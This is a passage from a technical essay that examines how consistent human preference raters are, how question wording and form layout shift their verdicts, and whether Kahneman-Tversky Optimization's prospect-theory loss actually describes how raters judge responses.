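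Such shifts could cancel out across a dataset if each kind of response were equally likely to appear beside a worse version of itself. They might not cancel when a developer samples all the candidates from one model. If the model usually writes short answers and only occasionally a long one, short answers will appear beside similar but worse ones far more often than long answers will.

None of the studies described here tested attraction, compromise or similarity effects on model responses. Zhang and colleagues mention training language models as one use for models of choice, but the effects they list come from consumer research. Position may also matter more in longer lists. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), people choosing among 48 songs favoured the early positions far more than most AI agents did. This may apply less to raters, because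 they have to place every response, while a listener can stop before the end of the list.

A test for the attraction effect would need only two groups of raters. One group ranks A, B and a worse version of A, and the other ranks A, B and a worse version of B, with the three candidates shown in random order in both groups. If the third candidate had no effect on how raters compare A and B, both groups would put A above B equally often.

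## Do the wording of the question and the form of the answer change the verdict?

Raters answer differently when someone rewords a request, spreads a form over two screens or asks for scores instead of choices. But people also change their answers when the task stays the same. Changed answers are therefore evidence of an effect only if they occur more often than ordinary inconsistency would produce, or if they mostly shift in one direction. Few studies of raters make that comparison, so some well-known figures are hard to interpret.

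### How often raters repeat their own verdict

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides a baseline for how consistently people judge the same pair of answers. Its participants compared two answers to each of several questions from their own ChatGPT histories, and one answer in each pair drew on stored personal information. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%.

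People who had called one response "much better" repeated their choice 74% of the time, compared with 59% for "slightly better", so the researchers tested their models only on the strong preferences. With so few comparisons, chance could explain this gap, and the true overall rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 79%. Overall, people didn't repeat 32% of their choices, but these weren't all reversals, because people could also switch to "about the same".

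A repeat rate of 68% doesn't mean that a third of the labels are worthless. Leave ties aside and suppose that a rater picks the response they favour with probability $p$ each time. Two verdicts on the same pair then agree with probability

$$p^2+(1-p)^2,$$

which is 68% when $p$ is 0.8. A rater who leans four to one towards a response has a real preference, and the Bradley-Terry model can learn from it.

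Raters who had firm preferences on 36% of pairs and chose at random on the other 64% would also agree with themselves 68% of the time. A third verdict on each pair wouldn't distinguish them from raters who always lean four to one, but a fourth would, because the raters who always lean four to one would split two against two on 15% of pairs, and the others on 24%.

### One answer scored twice

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated judgments in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers on a scale up to 100. They found 44 cases where the same person scored the same answer to the same message twice, at least 15 points apart. The average gap was 35 points. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100.

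They classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, answers from people with no opinion to report. Another 14 looked like constructed preferences. For example, a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got an 87 and later a 54 from the same person, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four cases looked like mistakes. In one, the chatbot had only repeated the user's words, and the rater gave it a 47 one time and a 1 the other. The last case seemed to be a real but unsettled opinion.

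These categories depend heavily on the researchers' judgment. They called a case a non-attitude largely when they couldn't think of a preference the rater might have held, so it is unsurprising that all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar small talk ended up in that category. A bored rater who moved the slider at random would also produce the same scores as an attentive rater with no opinion.

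We also can't tell how common the problem is, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected the 44 cases for their differing scores and don't report how many exact repeats people scored consistently. They report that the typical PRISM rater gave conflicting scores on 56% of similar pairs, but that figure seems to include different answers to the same message. The overall rate is almost the same for loosely similar messages (54%) and identical ones (55%), which suggests that it mostly reflects differences between the answers.

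Some of the 44 cases may reflect reference dependence. In the first turn of a PRISM conversation, people saw answers from several models side by side. A plain greeting might deserve a low score beside a warmer one and a high score beside a broken one. The researchers matched cases on the message, the answer and the model, but not on the other answers on the screen.

### Two wordings of one request

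The evidence on wording comes from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues used embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as numbers, to find seven pairs of similar requests. One researcher judged that three of the pairs asked for the same thing in different words. On those three, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points between the two wordings.

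| Request | Average harm, first wording | Average harm, second wording | People more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app for security research | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

The averages are more informative than the 16.7%. If wording affects ratings, it should usually shift them in the same direction, as it did for the reactor. For the security request, more than a fifth of people changed their ratings a lot, but in both directions, and the averages differ by only a point. Ratings might have varied as much if people had rated the same wording twice, but PluriHarms contains no exact repeats, so we can't check. More raters would average out the variation on the security request but not the 15-point shift on the reactor.

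Even the reactor requests may not be equivalent. One asks how to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the other how to maximise power while suppressing automatic shutdown. A careful reader could take the first for sabotage and the second for reckless engineering. With only three pairs, the overall rate also depends on which requests were included. Almost everyone thought the Goldman Sachs question was harmless, which left little room for disagreement.

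In each of the other four pairs, the researcher judged one request more harmful than the other, but in 7.9% of ratings that request scored more than 15 points below the milder one. One person rated the harm of a story about children tormenting a cat at 100 and that of a more graphic version at 6. Carelessness or confusion about the scale explains this better than wording does, and carelessness probably also accounts for part of the 16.7%.

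A follow-up survey of 15 people is inconclusive. The average harm score shifted by 17.7 points between wordings, but the shift was statistically significant for only one of the two pairs. Only about 13% of participants, or two people, shifted by 15 points or more, which is hard to reconcile with that average. One version of the survey also included the question "How much do you like this answer?" and another used "How much do you prefer this response?" Comparing the two would have tested the wording of a rater's question directly, but the published results cover only the harm requests.

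### What changes when inconsistent raters leave

PluriHarms is the only source for the finding that filtering out inconsistent raters flips 18.6% of majority harm verdicts, and it doesn't use repeated or reworded requests. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy. For each rater, they divided the variation in scores within a theme by the variation in random sets of that rater's scores. A low ratio counted as consistent.

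This measure favours raters who judge by topic. Suppose a theme contains three mild requests and three severe ones. A rater who gives all six a 90 because the topic sounds dangerous counts as more consistent than one who gives the mild ones a 20 and the severe ones a 90, though the second rater may have read more carefully. The more consistent half of the raters also gave harm scores about 13 points higher. Part of that link may come from the measure itself, because someone who gives every request on a topic a high harm score will look both strict and consistent.

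The researchers tested how filtering raters affects verdicts by repeatedly drawing five raters and taking the majority. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels from the more consistent half gave a different verdict on 17 requests, and panels from the less consistent half on 11. Together, these are 18.7% of the 150 requests in PluriHarms, so the headline figure probably combines both. Removing only the less consistent raters would then change about 11% of verdicts. Some of those changes would happen by chance, because a panel of five often splits three to two on a borderline request. A comparison with randomly chosen halves would show how many.

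Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that inattention could explain raters' inconsistency, but reply that it persists among raters who passed attention checks. This doesn't rule out lapses, since a person who passes one check can stop reading ten tasks later. The researchers also found that demographic, political and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so a few identifiable groups are unlikely to be causing it.

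### Scores against choices

People sometimes choose one gamble but put a higher price on another, so they might also choose one model response but give another a higher score. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected scores and choices for answers from Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot. People scored single answers from 1 to 7. In a separate task, people saw two answers and picked the better one or called them equal. The researchers converted the scores into choices and compared them with the choices people had made for 500 pairs.

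| | Chosen: equal | Chosen: response 1 | Chosen: response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Response 1 scored higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Response 2 scored higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two formats agreed on only 40.6% of pairs, but most of the mismatches involved a tie. In 45% of pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, while the formats produced opposite winners in only 14%. Ties are common on a seven-point scale because two decent answers can both get a 6 even if one looks better side by side. When both formats produced a winner, it was the same response about two thirds of the time.

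Disagreement between people may explain much of the rest. Bansal and colleagues also found that one person's choice matched the majority of three other people's 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when one side called a tie and the other picked a winner. By the same rule, scores and choices match 63% of the time (40.6% plus half of 45%). Changing the format may therefore have reduced agreement no more than changing the person did. The comparison is rough, because a majority of three is steadier than a single rater, but it makes the 40.6% much less striking.

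Whether people compare two answers or score them separately probably changes the verdict for some pairs. In one example, people who compared two answers liked the denser one and found the other dull, but people who scored them separately marked the dense one down for not following the instructions. In another, the denser answer scored higher when the answers were rated separately, but people who saw both preferred the more accurate one. Hsee found the same kind of reversal with music dictionaries. To measure how often this happens with model responses, the same people would have to use both formats and repeat one of them.

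The format of the human evaluation also affected which model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on an AI judge's scores and another on its choices, then used each to select the best of 64 answers. Human evaluators compared the selected answers with those of an older OpenAI model. The base model alone won 33.9% of these comparisons. It won 39.2% when the score-trained reward model selected its answers, and 45.1% when the choice-trained one did. When the evaluators gave scores instead, the score-trained reward model improved the result by 5 points and the choice-trained one by 4.3. A developer would therefore pick the choice-trained reward model after testing with choices, but would see almost no difference after testing with scores.

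### One screen or several

The clearest evidence for a format effect comes from *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023), which randomly assigned 917 American crowdworkers to five versions of a form for labelling tweets. All five groups were given the same 3,000 tweets and the same definitions of hate speech and offensive language, and three people labelled each tweet in each version.

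| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for the whole batch, then offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive language for the whole batch, then hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Putting both labels on one screen reduced the share of tweets labeled offensive by about 7 percentage points compared with two screens per tweet. Workers were randomly assigned to a layout, so differences between workers are unlikely to explain the gap. Kern and colleagues suggest two reasons. Workers may have ticked the first box that fitted and moved on, even though they could tick both. Or seeing the two categories together may have made them think harder about the difference and apply each one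 more narrowly. Reversing the order of the boxes would have helped to separate these explanations, and the researchers say they should have included that version.

Fatigue could explain part of the difference between the last two layouts. Workers went through the whole batch twice and applied each label less often when it came second. But on the second pass they answered a new question about tweets they had already judged, so their earlier answers may also have influenced them.

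The layout also affected models trained on the labels. Kern and colleagues trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model, separately on the labels from each layout. They then compared the models' predictions for offensive language on tweets that none had seen in training. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement between the model trained on one-screen labels and the others was 0.68 to 0.75, compared with 0.86 to 0.90 among the other four. For hate speech, the one-screen model didn't stand out.

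The one-screen model was also slightly less accurate on offensive language, at 77% compared with 79% to 80% for the rest. However, the test used labels from all five layouts, and the other four had produced more "offensive" labels. The lower accuracy shows that the one-screen labels were different, but not necessarily worse.

### Checking for errors before giving a score

Some forms ask raters to look for particular faults before they judge a response overall. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, one group of crowdworkers checked each response for ten kinds of error, including repetition and false claims, and then scored it from 1 to 5. A second group gave only the score. In almost every case, the errors correlated more strongly with the first group's scores than with the second group's. Hosking and colleagues conclude that the checklist primed people to give those errors more weight.

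The design can't establish that. In the first group, the same people marked the errors and gave the scores, so anyone who disliked a response could both score it low and find more fault with it. The second group's scores came from people who hadn't marked the errors, which alone would weaken the correlation. A third group could solve the problem by marking the errors for both sets of scores.

Dislike probably affected the error marks. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included some answers that a model had written for a different question. These should have counted as irrelevant, but there was no reason to expect them to contain more false claims or contradict themselves more often. The workers still marked them down for both. A worker's overall impression of an answer can therefore influence how they fill in a checklist, and filling in the checklist may also change that impression.

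The average scores hardly moved:

| Source of the responses | Score only | Score after checking for errors |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 40B | 3.79 | 3.66 |
| MPT 30B | 3.76 | 3.77 |
| Human-written references | 3.62 | 3.50 |
| Command 52B | 3.59 | 3.51 |
| Command 6B | 3.49 | 3.52 |

The largest change was 0.13 points, but the sources were so close that their order changed. Falcon lost first place to MPT, and the human-written references fell from third to last. Differences this small could be chance, so a developer shouldn't rely much on either ranking.

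The tone of a response also affected how often people found its errors. Hosking and colleagues instructed models to sound either confident or cautious, then checked a sample of the answers themselves. Crowdworkers found factual errors in 2.2% of the confident answers, while the researchers found them in 24.6%. For cautious answers, the figures were 7.1% and 12.5%. This suggests that raters miss more errors when an answer sounds confident, even when they have been told to look for them. It isn't a pure framing effect, though, because the instructions changed the content of the answers as well as their tone.

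### Choices that raters didn't notice had changed

In choice blindness experiments, the experimenter secretly replaces the option a person chose and asks them to explain their choice. In a study with photographs of faces, people failed to notice 87% of the swaps. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the same thing with 50 online raters, who each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. In four of the comparisons, the next page showed the response the rater had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it. Raters didn't point out the swap in 182 of the 200 cases (91%).

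This doesn't mean that raters believed they had chosen the other response in 91% of cases. Language models sorted the written explanations, with some manual checks:

| Explanation | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| Pointed out the swap | 9.0% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the original choice | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the substituted response | 21.0% |
| Too vague to tell, such as "Good response. I like it" | 35.5% |

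In about a third of cases, people apparently remembered something about the response they had picked, even though they didn't object. Nine people who never reported a swap during the task described one in a questionnaire afterwards. Some raters may have noticed and kept quiet because they assumed a technical fault or thought complaining wasn't worth the trouble.

Participants may also have found little to remember in the pairs. They agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If both responses seemed mediocre, participants could easily forget which one they had chosen. The experiment therefore shows that raters often remember their choice poorly or have little commitment to it.

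It doesn't show that 91% of labels are wrong. The rater had already chosen before the swap, and ordinary platforms don't swap responses. A person can forget a choice and still make it again tomorrow, so only a repeat test can measure whether preferences are stable. (Wu also trained reward models on deliberately corrupted labels, a separate experiment that a later section covers.)

Choice blindness is also not a form of loss aversion. The raters lost nothing of value, and people can't feel a substitution as a loss if they don't notice it. The result gives little sign that raters become attached to the response they pick in the way that owners seem to become attached to a mug.

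### Telling the explanations apart

The same unstable label can come from framing, the format of the answer, inattention or the absence of any preference. Each predicts a different pattern:

| Explanation | What would support it | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Equivalent wordings shift people in one direction | The 15-point shift for the reactor, if the two requests are equivalent |
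| Format | A different form changes more verdicts than an exact repeat, or shifts averages between random groups | The five layouts for labelling tweets |
| Inattention | Errors where the right answer is obvious | High scores for a chatbot that only repeated the user's words |
| No preference | Attentive raters split evenly when they judge the same pair many times | Greetings that got both very low and very high scores, though inattention could explain these too |

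One experiment could test all four. Each rater would judge a pair of responses twice, with at least the 20 intervening items that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend to prevent recall. The second judgment would be randomly assigned to be an exact repeat, to use a reworded question or to use a different form of answer. Suppose 32% of verdicts change on exact repeats and 40% change after rewording (the second figure is invented). Rewording would then account for about 8 percentage points.

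Pairs with an obvious winner would identify inattentive raters. A rater who judges these correctly but splits evenly over four or more verdicts on a close pair probably has no preference between the two responses. Some raters should also have a "no opinion" option, since Ghafouri and colleagues note that survey answers shift dramatically when people can say "I don't know". Raters in a hurry could choose it to skip work, but they would then also choose it often on the obvious pairs.

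A test for framing effects must reword the question without changing its meaning. "Is this response accurate?" and "Is this response accurate and complete?" may get different answers because the second adds a requirement, and that difference wouldn't be a framing effect.

Asking raters the same question repeatedly also can't reveal that they understand a word differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another comforting. Both will repeat their own verdicts reliably but disagree with each other, and to learn why, the developer will need to ask them what they thought the question meant.

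## Do losses built on prospect theory describe the rater?

The formula behind Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) does not describe how a rater judges, although its value function, reference point and separate weights for good and bad examples all come from prospect theory. The value function applies to changes in the model's probabilities, the reference point is a statistic of the training batch, and developers usually set the two weights equal. KTO can still be a good training method, but its benchmark results provide very little information about raters.

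### From a thumbs-up to a training signal

Suppose one user gives carpet response A a thumbs-up and another gives response B a thumbs-down. KTO uses each label on its own. For a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, the implied reward is the same log ratio as in DPO:

$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Suppose responses A and B each have 200 tokens (words or pieces of words). If training has made each of A's tokens 2% more likely, A's reward is 200 × log 1.02, or about 4. If it has made each of B's tokens 1% less likely, B's reward is about −2.

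KTO measures these rewards from a reference point, $z_0$, which is the average reward of the responses that the new model would itself write. This average equals the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the new model and the reference model, so it is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. Ethayarajh and colleagues explain that this reference point makes the model learn what is good about a particular good example. If the model raises the example's probability in a crude way, it also moves further from the reference model, so $z_0$ rises too and the example's reward does not increase relative to it.

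Computing $z_0$ exactly would require generating new responses throughout training, which is slow. KTO instead estimates it by pairing each prompt in a batch with the response to a different prompt. In a batch of three, KTO might pair the carpet question with an answer about taxes, the tax question with a poem, and the poem request with the carpet answer. If the log ratios for these pairs are 2.5, −0.5 and 1.0, the estimate is their average, 1.0, and every example in the batch shares it. If the average is negative, KTO uses zero. The correctly matched responses would give a poor estimate, because people often picked them for being especially good or bad, and their rewards are unusually large.

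The last step turns the distance from $z_0$ into a value:

$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r-z_0)\big) & \text{if the label is "desirable",}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-r)\big) & \text{if it is "undesirable".}\end{cases}$$

The loss for each example is its weight, $\lambda_D$ or $\lambda_U$, minus $v$. The logistic function $\sigma$ replaces Tversky and Kahneman's power function, whose exponent made training numerically unstable. Like the power function, $\sigma$ flattens out on both sides of the reference point, and a larger $\beta$ makes it flatten sooner.

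With $z_0$ at 1, $\beta$ at 0.1 and both weights at 1, response A is 3 above the reference point. Its value is $\sigma(0.3)$, about 0.57, and its loss is 0.43. Response B is 3 below the reference point, which is the right side for an undesirable response, so its value and loss are the same as A's. Training then pushes A's probability up and B's down with a force proportional to

$$\lambda\,\beta\,\sigma(\beta z)\,\big(1-\sigma(\beta z)\big),\qquad z=r-z_0.$$

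The force is 0.025 at the reference point, 0.024 for A and B, and 0.0007 for a response 50 above or below the reference point.

### What makes a loss "human-aware"

Ethayarajh and colleagues place KTO in a family they call human-aware losses, or HALOs. A loss belongs to the family if it can be written as an average of terms of the form

$$a_{x,y}\;v_{x,y}\big(r(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{Q}[r(x,Y')]\big),$$

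plus a constant. Here $r$ is the log ratio, possibly rescaled, and $Q$ is a set of comparison responses whose average reward serves as the reference point. The coefficient $a_{x,y}$ can't be zero and the value function can't decrease anywhere. Only $Q$ may depend on the models.

DPO qualifies if we read its formula as the value of the chosen response. The comparison set contains only the rejected response, and the value function is $\log\sigma$.

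The proof for PPO-Clip, a standard RLHF algorithm, is more complicated. PPO-Clip uses the ratio of each token's probability under the model in training to its probability under the model's previous version. If the token did better than expected, the algorithm raises this ratio, but gives no further credit once it passes a limit such as 1.2. If the token did worse, the algorithm lowers the ratio to a limit such as 0.8. Written in terms of the log ratio $z$, the value function is $e^z$ with a cap at 1.2 or a floor at 0.8. The reference point then has to be zero, so the proof mixes the old and new models in whatever proportion makes the average log ratio exactly zero. Such a mixture always exists, because the average is zero or higher under the new model and zero or lower under the old one. The proof works, but the mixture is not based on any person's expectations.

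A loss can belong to the family without loss aversion or a curve that flattens, so a straight line qualifies. A technical requirement does exclude some methods, because the loss must be constant whenever the two models are identical.

DPO's value function is steeper for losses than for gains. It rises by 0.38 when $z$ goes from 0 to 1 and falls by 0.62 when $z$ goes from 0 to −1, as if a loss counted 1.6 times as much as a gain. But its values at 1 and −1 are −0.31 and −1.31, which are the penalties for an expected and an unexpected label in the first carpet example with the sign reversed. Those penalties came from the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes a rater with no reference point and no loss aversion. The curve is steeper for losses because an unexpected label is informative about the scores, and this doesn't require a loss-averse rater. KTO with equal weights treats gains and losses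 of the same size symmetrically, so it has less loss aversion than DPO, the method it was meant to improve on.

### The 2024 experiments

The original tests used Pythia models with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters and Llama models with 7 to 30 billion, all now old. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained them on three public preference datasets, splitting each pair into two separately labeled answers for KTO. GPT-4 then compared the models' answers with reference answers from the data.

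When supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) came first, KTO was competitive with DPO at every size. Without that step, KTO did better on all three Llama models, partly because DPO alone produced long, rambling answers. The difference was significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters, but not on the Pythia models. KTO also worked with lopsided data. On Llama-7B it still outperformed DPO after the researchers discarded 90% of the good examples and raised the weight on the rest to 13.33.

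In a separate test, paid workers compared reference answers with answers from two versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, one trained with KTO and the other with DPO. They preferred the KTO version's answer to the reference 72.9% of the time and the DPO version's 62.1% of the time, in 214 comparisons each. This is decent evidence that people liked the KTO version's answers, but not evidence of why they liked them.

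The experiments that changed parts of the formula look more relevant to psychology. They tested another 7-billion-parameter model on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, and GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

| Training loss | BBH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Standard KTO | 52.6 | 53.5 |
| KTO with $z_0$ fixed at zero | 49.0 | 49.5 |
| KTO with DPO's value function | 43.2 | 42.5 |
| KTO with a linear value function | 6.1 | 42.0 |
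| DPO | 44.1 | 40.0 |

Removing the reference point lowered the score by 3.6 points on BBH and 4.0 on GSM8K. Using a linear value function made BBH performance collapse, although the GSM8K score stayed slightly above DPO's.

The collapse can be explained without assuming that people have reference points and respond less and less to larger gains. With a straight line, an undesirable example pushes with the same force however improbable the model has already made it, so training can keep lowering its probability without limit and damage the model's other abilities. A curve that levels off prevents this.

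The dataset makes the psychological conclusion even harder to defend. These versions of KTO were all trained on UltraFeedback, whose labels came from an AI model. The data therefore contained no human rater's reference point for $z_0$ to capture, but removing $z_0$ still hurt performance.

### KTO in later comparisons

KTO outperformed DPO in early results, but *ConfPO* (2025) lists it among the many DPO variants without a consistent advantage over the original.

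In the most controlled comparison, *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) kept the models, data and software the same and changed only the loss. Over five runs each on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, KTO averaged 50.5% on GSM8K and DPO 49.8%, a difference easily explained by chance. At 7 billion parameters, KTO scored 80.2% and DPO 83.9%. None of the 19 alternatives to plain DPO was significantly better than it. On general benchmarks outside mathematics, the choice of algorithm made almost no difference.

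Li's test may have put KTO at a disadvantage, because it used the same learning rate for KTO and DPO, and Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a rate two to ten times higher for KTO. However, their own main comparisons also used DPO's rate, and KTO did well. Li's preference pairs came from models' own attempts at mathematics problems, so the test doesn't measure how KTO handles inconsistent human labels, where it is supposed to be strongest.

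Results also depend on the task. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained models on one kind of material and tested them on another. After training on cybercrime requests without prior fine-tuning, a 7-billion-parameter model gave safe answers to requests about violence 76.5% of the time with KTO and 58.1% with DPO. In summarisation, the two methods had similar drops. A Llama model trained on Reddit posts lost 30 points with KTO and 32 with DPO when tested on news articles, though KTO without prior fine-tuning lost 38. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the way developers adapt a model to new material matters more than the choice of loss function.

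In *MR-ALIGN*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) used KTO as a baseline for factual questions and compared it with supervised fine-tuning. On Qwen3-8B, KTO was about one point more accurate on two question sets. On a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, it was 2.5 and 7.6 points less accurate on the same sets.

If KTO had captured something general about human judgment, its advantage might be expected to be steadier, at least on human labels. But even a steady advantage would be weak evidence, since a loss can train good models for reasons unrelated to the psychological theory behind it. A better test is to compare each part of the formula with what a rater does.

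### Probability is not perceived quality

A user who approves the carpet answer has judged its advice. KTO's value function applies to the change in how likely the model is to write that answer, which the user never sees. At the start of training, the model being trained and the reference model are identical, so every response has a reward of zero and $z_0$ is also zero. Every response therefore lies exactly at the reference point, whether users loved or hated it.

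The derivation of DPO gives a reason to read the log ratio as quality, since after ideal training it would match the true reward up to scale and a prompt-specific term. That is enough to rank the responses to one prompt but not to distinguish gains from losses, because the prompt-specific term shifts all their rewards equally and can move a response from one side of a reference point to the other.

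Ethayarajh and colleagues prove a version of this themselves. Two reward functions that differ by a prompt-specific term lead to the same ideal model and the same Bradley-Terry choices, but they lead to different values if the reference point stays fixed. They use this result to argue that fitting preferences well doesn't guarantee maximum value for people.

### The reference point that no rater saw

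The reference point $z_0$ is not based on any standard that a rater might use, such as the previous response. It depends on how far the model has moved since training began, so it changes from batch to batch, even though the user rated the response with a single click, perhaps months earlier.

Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of $z_0$ is biased but point out that a person's reference point would be biased too. People don't know everything a model could have written, so they would give too much weight to outputs they had recently judged, even ones unrelated to the current prompt. The mismatched pairs resemble this only a little, because a training batch normally mixes labels from many people in random order, and the carpet rater probably hadn't just read the tax answer and the poem.

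Ethayarajh and colleagues also say that developers can set $z_0$ to zero, rather than estimate it, to save computation when the model has already had supervised fine-tuning on the same good examples. This is sensible engineering, but it would not change the raters' expectations.

### Weights that favour gains

In prospect theory, $\lambda$ applies to any outcome below the reference point, whereas in KTO, $\lambda_U$ applies to any example with a thumbs-down, whether its reward is above or below the reference point $z_0$. The two weights would apply to the same examples if training ended with every thumbs-up example above $z_0$ and every thumbs-down example below it. Until then, a thumbs-up example below $z_0$ still gets the weight for thumbs-up examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a loss that would switch weights at the reference point, but leave its design to future work.

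*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual psychological explanation, that people feel losses more strongly than gains, so a thumbs-down "should produce a stronger gradient". But a few lines later it lists both default weights as 1.0. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) and *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) trained with those equal weights.

When developers do change the weights, the usual reason is that they have more of one label than the other. With $n_D$ desirable and $n_U$ undesirable examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend

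$$1\le\frac{\lambda_D\,n_D}{\lambda_U\,n_U}\le\frac32.$$

With one good example for every ten bad ones, this means a weight of 10 to 15 on the good ones. After adjusting for the number of each, good examples count as much as bad ones or up to 50% more. Loss aversion would give bad examples more weight, and a $\lambda$ of 2.25 would put the ratio of good to bad at 0.44. The range came from trial and error, and the explanation offered for it is that most benchmarks reward good outputs more than they punish bad ones. For tasks such as preventing toxic output, the advice is to consider weighting bad examples more heavily. In both cases the weights are chosen to suit the task, without measuring how raters feel about losses.

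The same 7-billion-parameter model shows what happens when the weight on good examples changes and the weight on bad ones stays at 1:

| Weight on good examples | Implied loss aversion | BBH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 30.5 | 47.0 |
| 0.75 | 1.33 | 50.6 | 52.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 52.6 | 53.5 |
| 1.33 | 0.75 | 45.4 | 52.0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 45.3 | 43.0 |

Setting loss aversion near the classic estimate lowered the BBH score by 22 points, while setting it near the lower meta-analytic average of 1.31 did little harm. Favouring gains with a weight of 1.33, which is inside the recommended range, also lowered the score, by 7 points. These results support equal weights for this dataset and these benchmarks, but they aren't an estimate of anyone's $\lambda$.

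Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, adapted the HALO form to control tasks, using labels for safe and unsafe stretches of behaviour. They describe their two weights as reflecting loss aversion, but set them from the numbers of safe and unsafe examples and a tuning parameter, rather than from evidence about how people weigh losses.

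Ethayarajh and colleagues claim less for their losses than many who cite them do. They explain "human-aware" as an analogy with "hardware-aware" software, which programmers design around the limits of a machine, and deny that a simple loss fully accounts for human behaviour. They also write that a value function for monetary gambles is "almost certainly different" from how people perceive the quality of text. In their conclusion they go further and suggest that such losses succeed partly because they reflect human biases. Their experiments don't test that suggestion, since none of them compares the value function with people's ratings.

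### Does KTO filter out bad labels?

A more practical argument for KTO is that it gives little weight to labels that are probably wrong. Suppose a user accidentally clicks thumbs-up on a terrible answer that the model has already learned to avoid. If the answer's reward is 50 below $z_0$ and $\beta$ is 0.1, the label gets less than 3% of the weight it would have at the reference point. With the same $\beta$, DPO gives nearly its maximum weight to a pair in which the rejected response has a reward 50 higher than the chosen one.

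Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that KTO's update to the model shrinks to zero as the reward moves far from $z_0$ in either direction, provided that the gradient of the response's log probability stays bounded. They add that the model may therefore learn too little from examples whose labels are correct but hard to learn, and suggest countering this with a lower $\beta$ and more passes through the data.

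This filter handles accidental clicks better than it handles shifting reference points. Sequence effects were strongest in close cases, where a small influence can change the verdict. The model is unlikely to score such responses as clearly good or bad, so many of their rewards will be near $z_0$, where KTO learns most from each label. The filter would therefore leave the biased labels with nearly full weight.

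A further theorem concerns raters who contradict each other. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, and a share $p$ of raters, more than half, prefers A to B. Under ideal DPO training, the new model's odds of writing A rather than B are

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}.$$

With a 51% majority for A and $\beta$ at 0.1, DPO multiplies the odds of A over B by about 1.5. If the reference model was twice as likely to write B as A, the trained model still favours B, against the majority. With a 60% majority the factor is about 58, so the trained model favours B only if the reference model was more than about 58 times as likely to write B as A. KTO, by contrast, raises A's probability relative to B's at every update, if the two weights are equal and the reference point stays fixed during the update.

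The theorem compares the end of DPO training with a single step of KTO. DPO's early steps also favour A, but they stop at a point that reflects the size of the majority. Under the theorem's conditions KTO has no such stopping point, so with enough training even a 51% majority could lead the model to favour A almost exclusively. That helps if the majority is right. If a common reference point has tipped an even split, as in an earlier example, KTO may magnify the shift more than ideal DPO does. In their impact statement, Ethayarajh and colleagues raise a related concern, that favouring the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness.

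### From perceived value to perceived probability

KTO leaves out prospect theory's account of how people distort probabilities. Suppose a gamble offers a 60% chance of $50, a 20% chance of $100 and a 20% chance of a loss. A typical person might act as if the chance of $100 were 30% and the chance of $50 were 50%, because people give extreme outcomes too much weight and moderate ones too little.

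Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, apply this idea to training. Online training, in which the model keeps generating new responses to learn from, usually works better than offline training on a fixed dataset. They argue that this is because people judge a model by what they believe it can produce, and fresh responses come closer to this belief than old responses from other models. To get the same benefit from a fixed dataset, they propose two changes that can be made to DPO, KTO or GRPO (a relative of PPO that scores each response against others to the same prompt).

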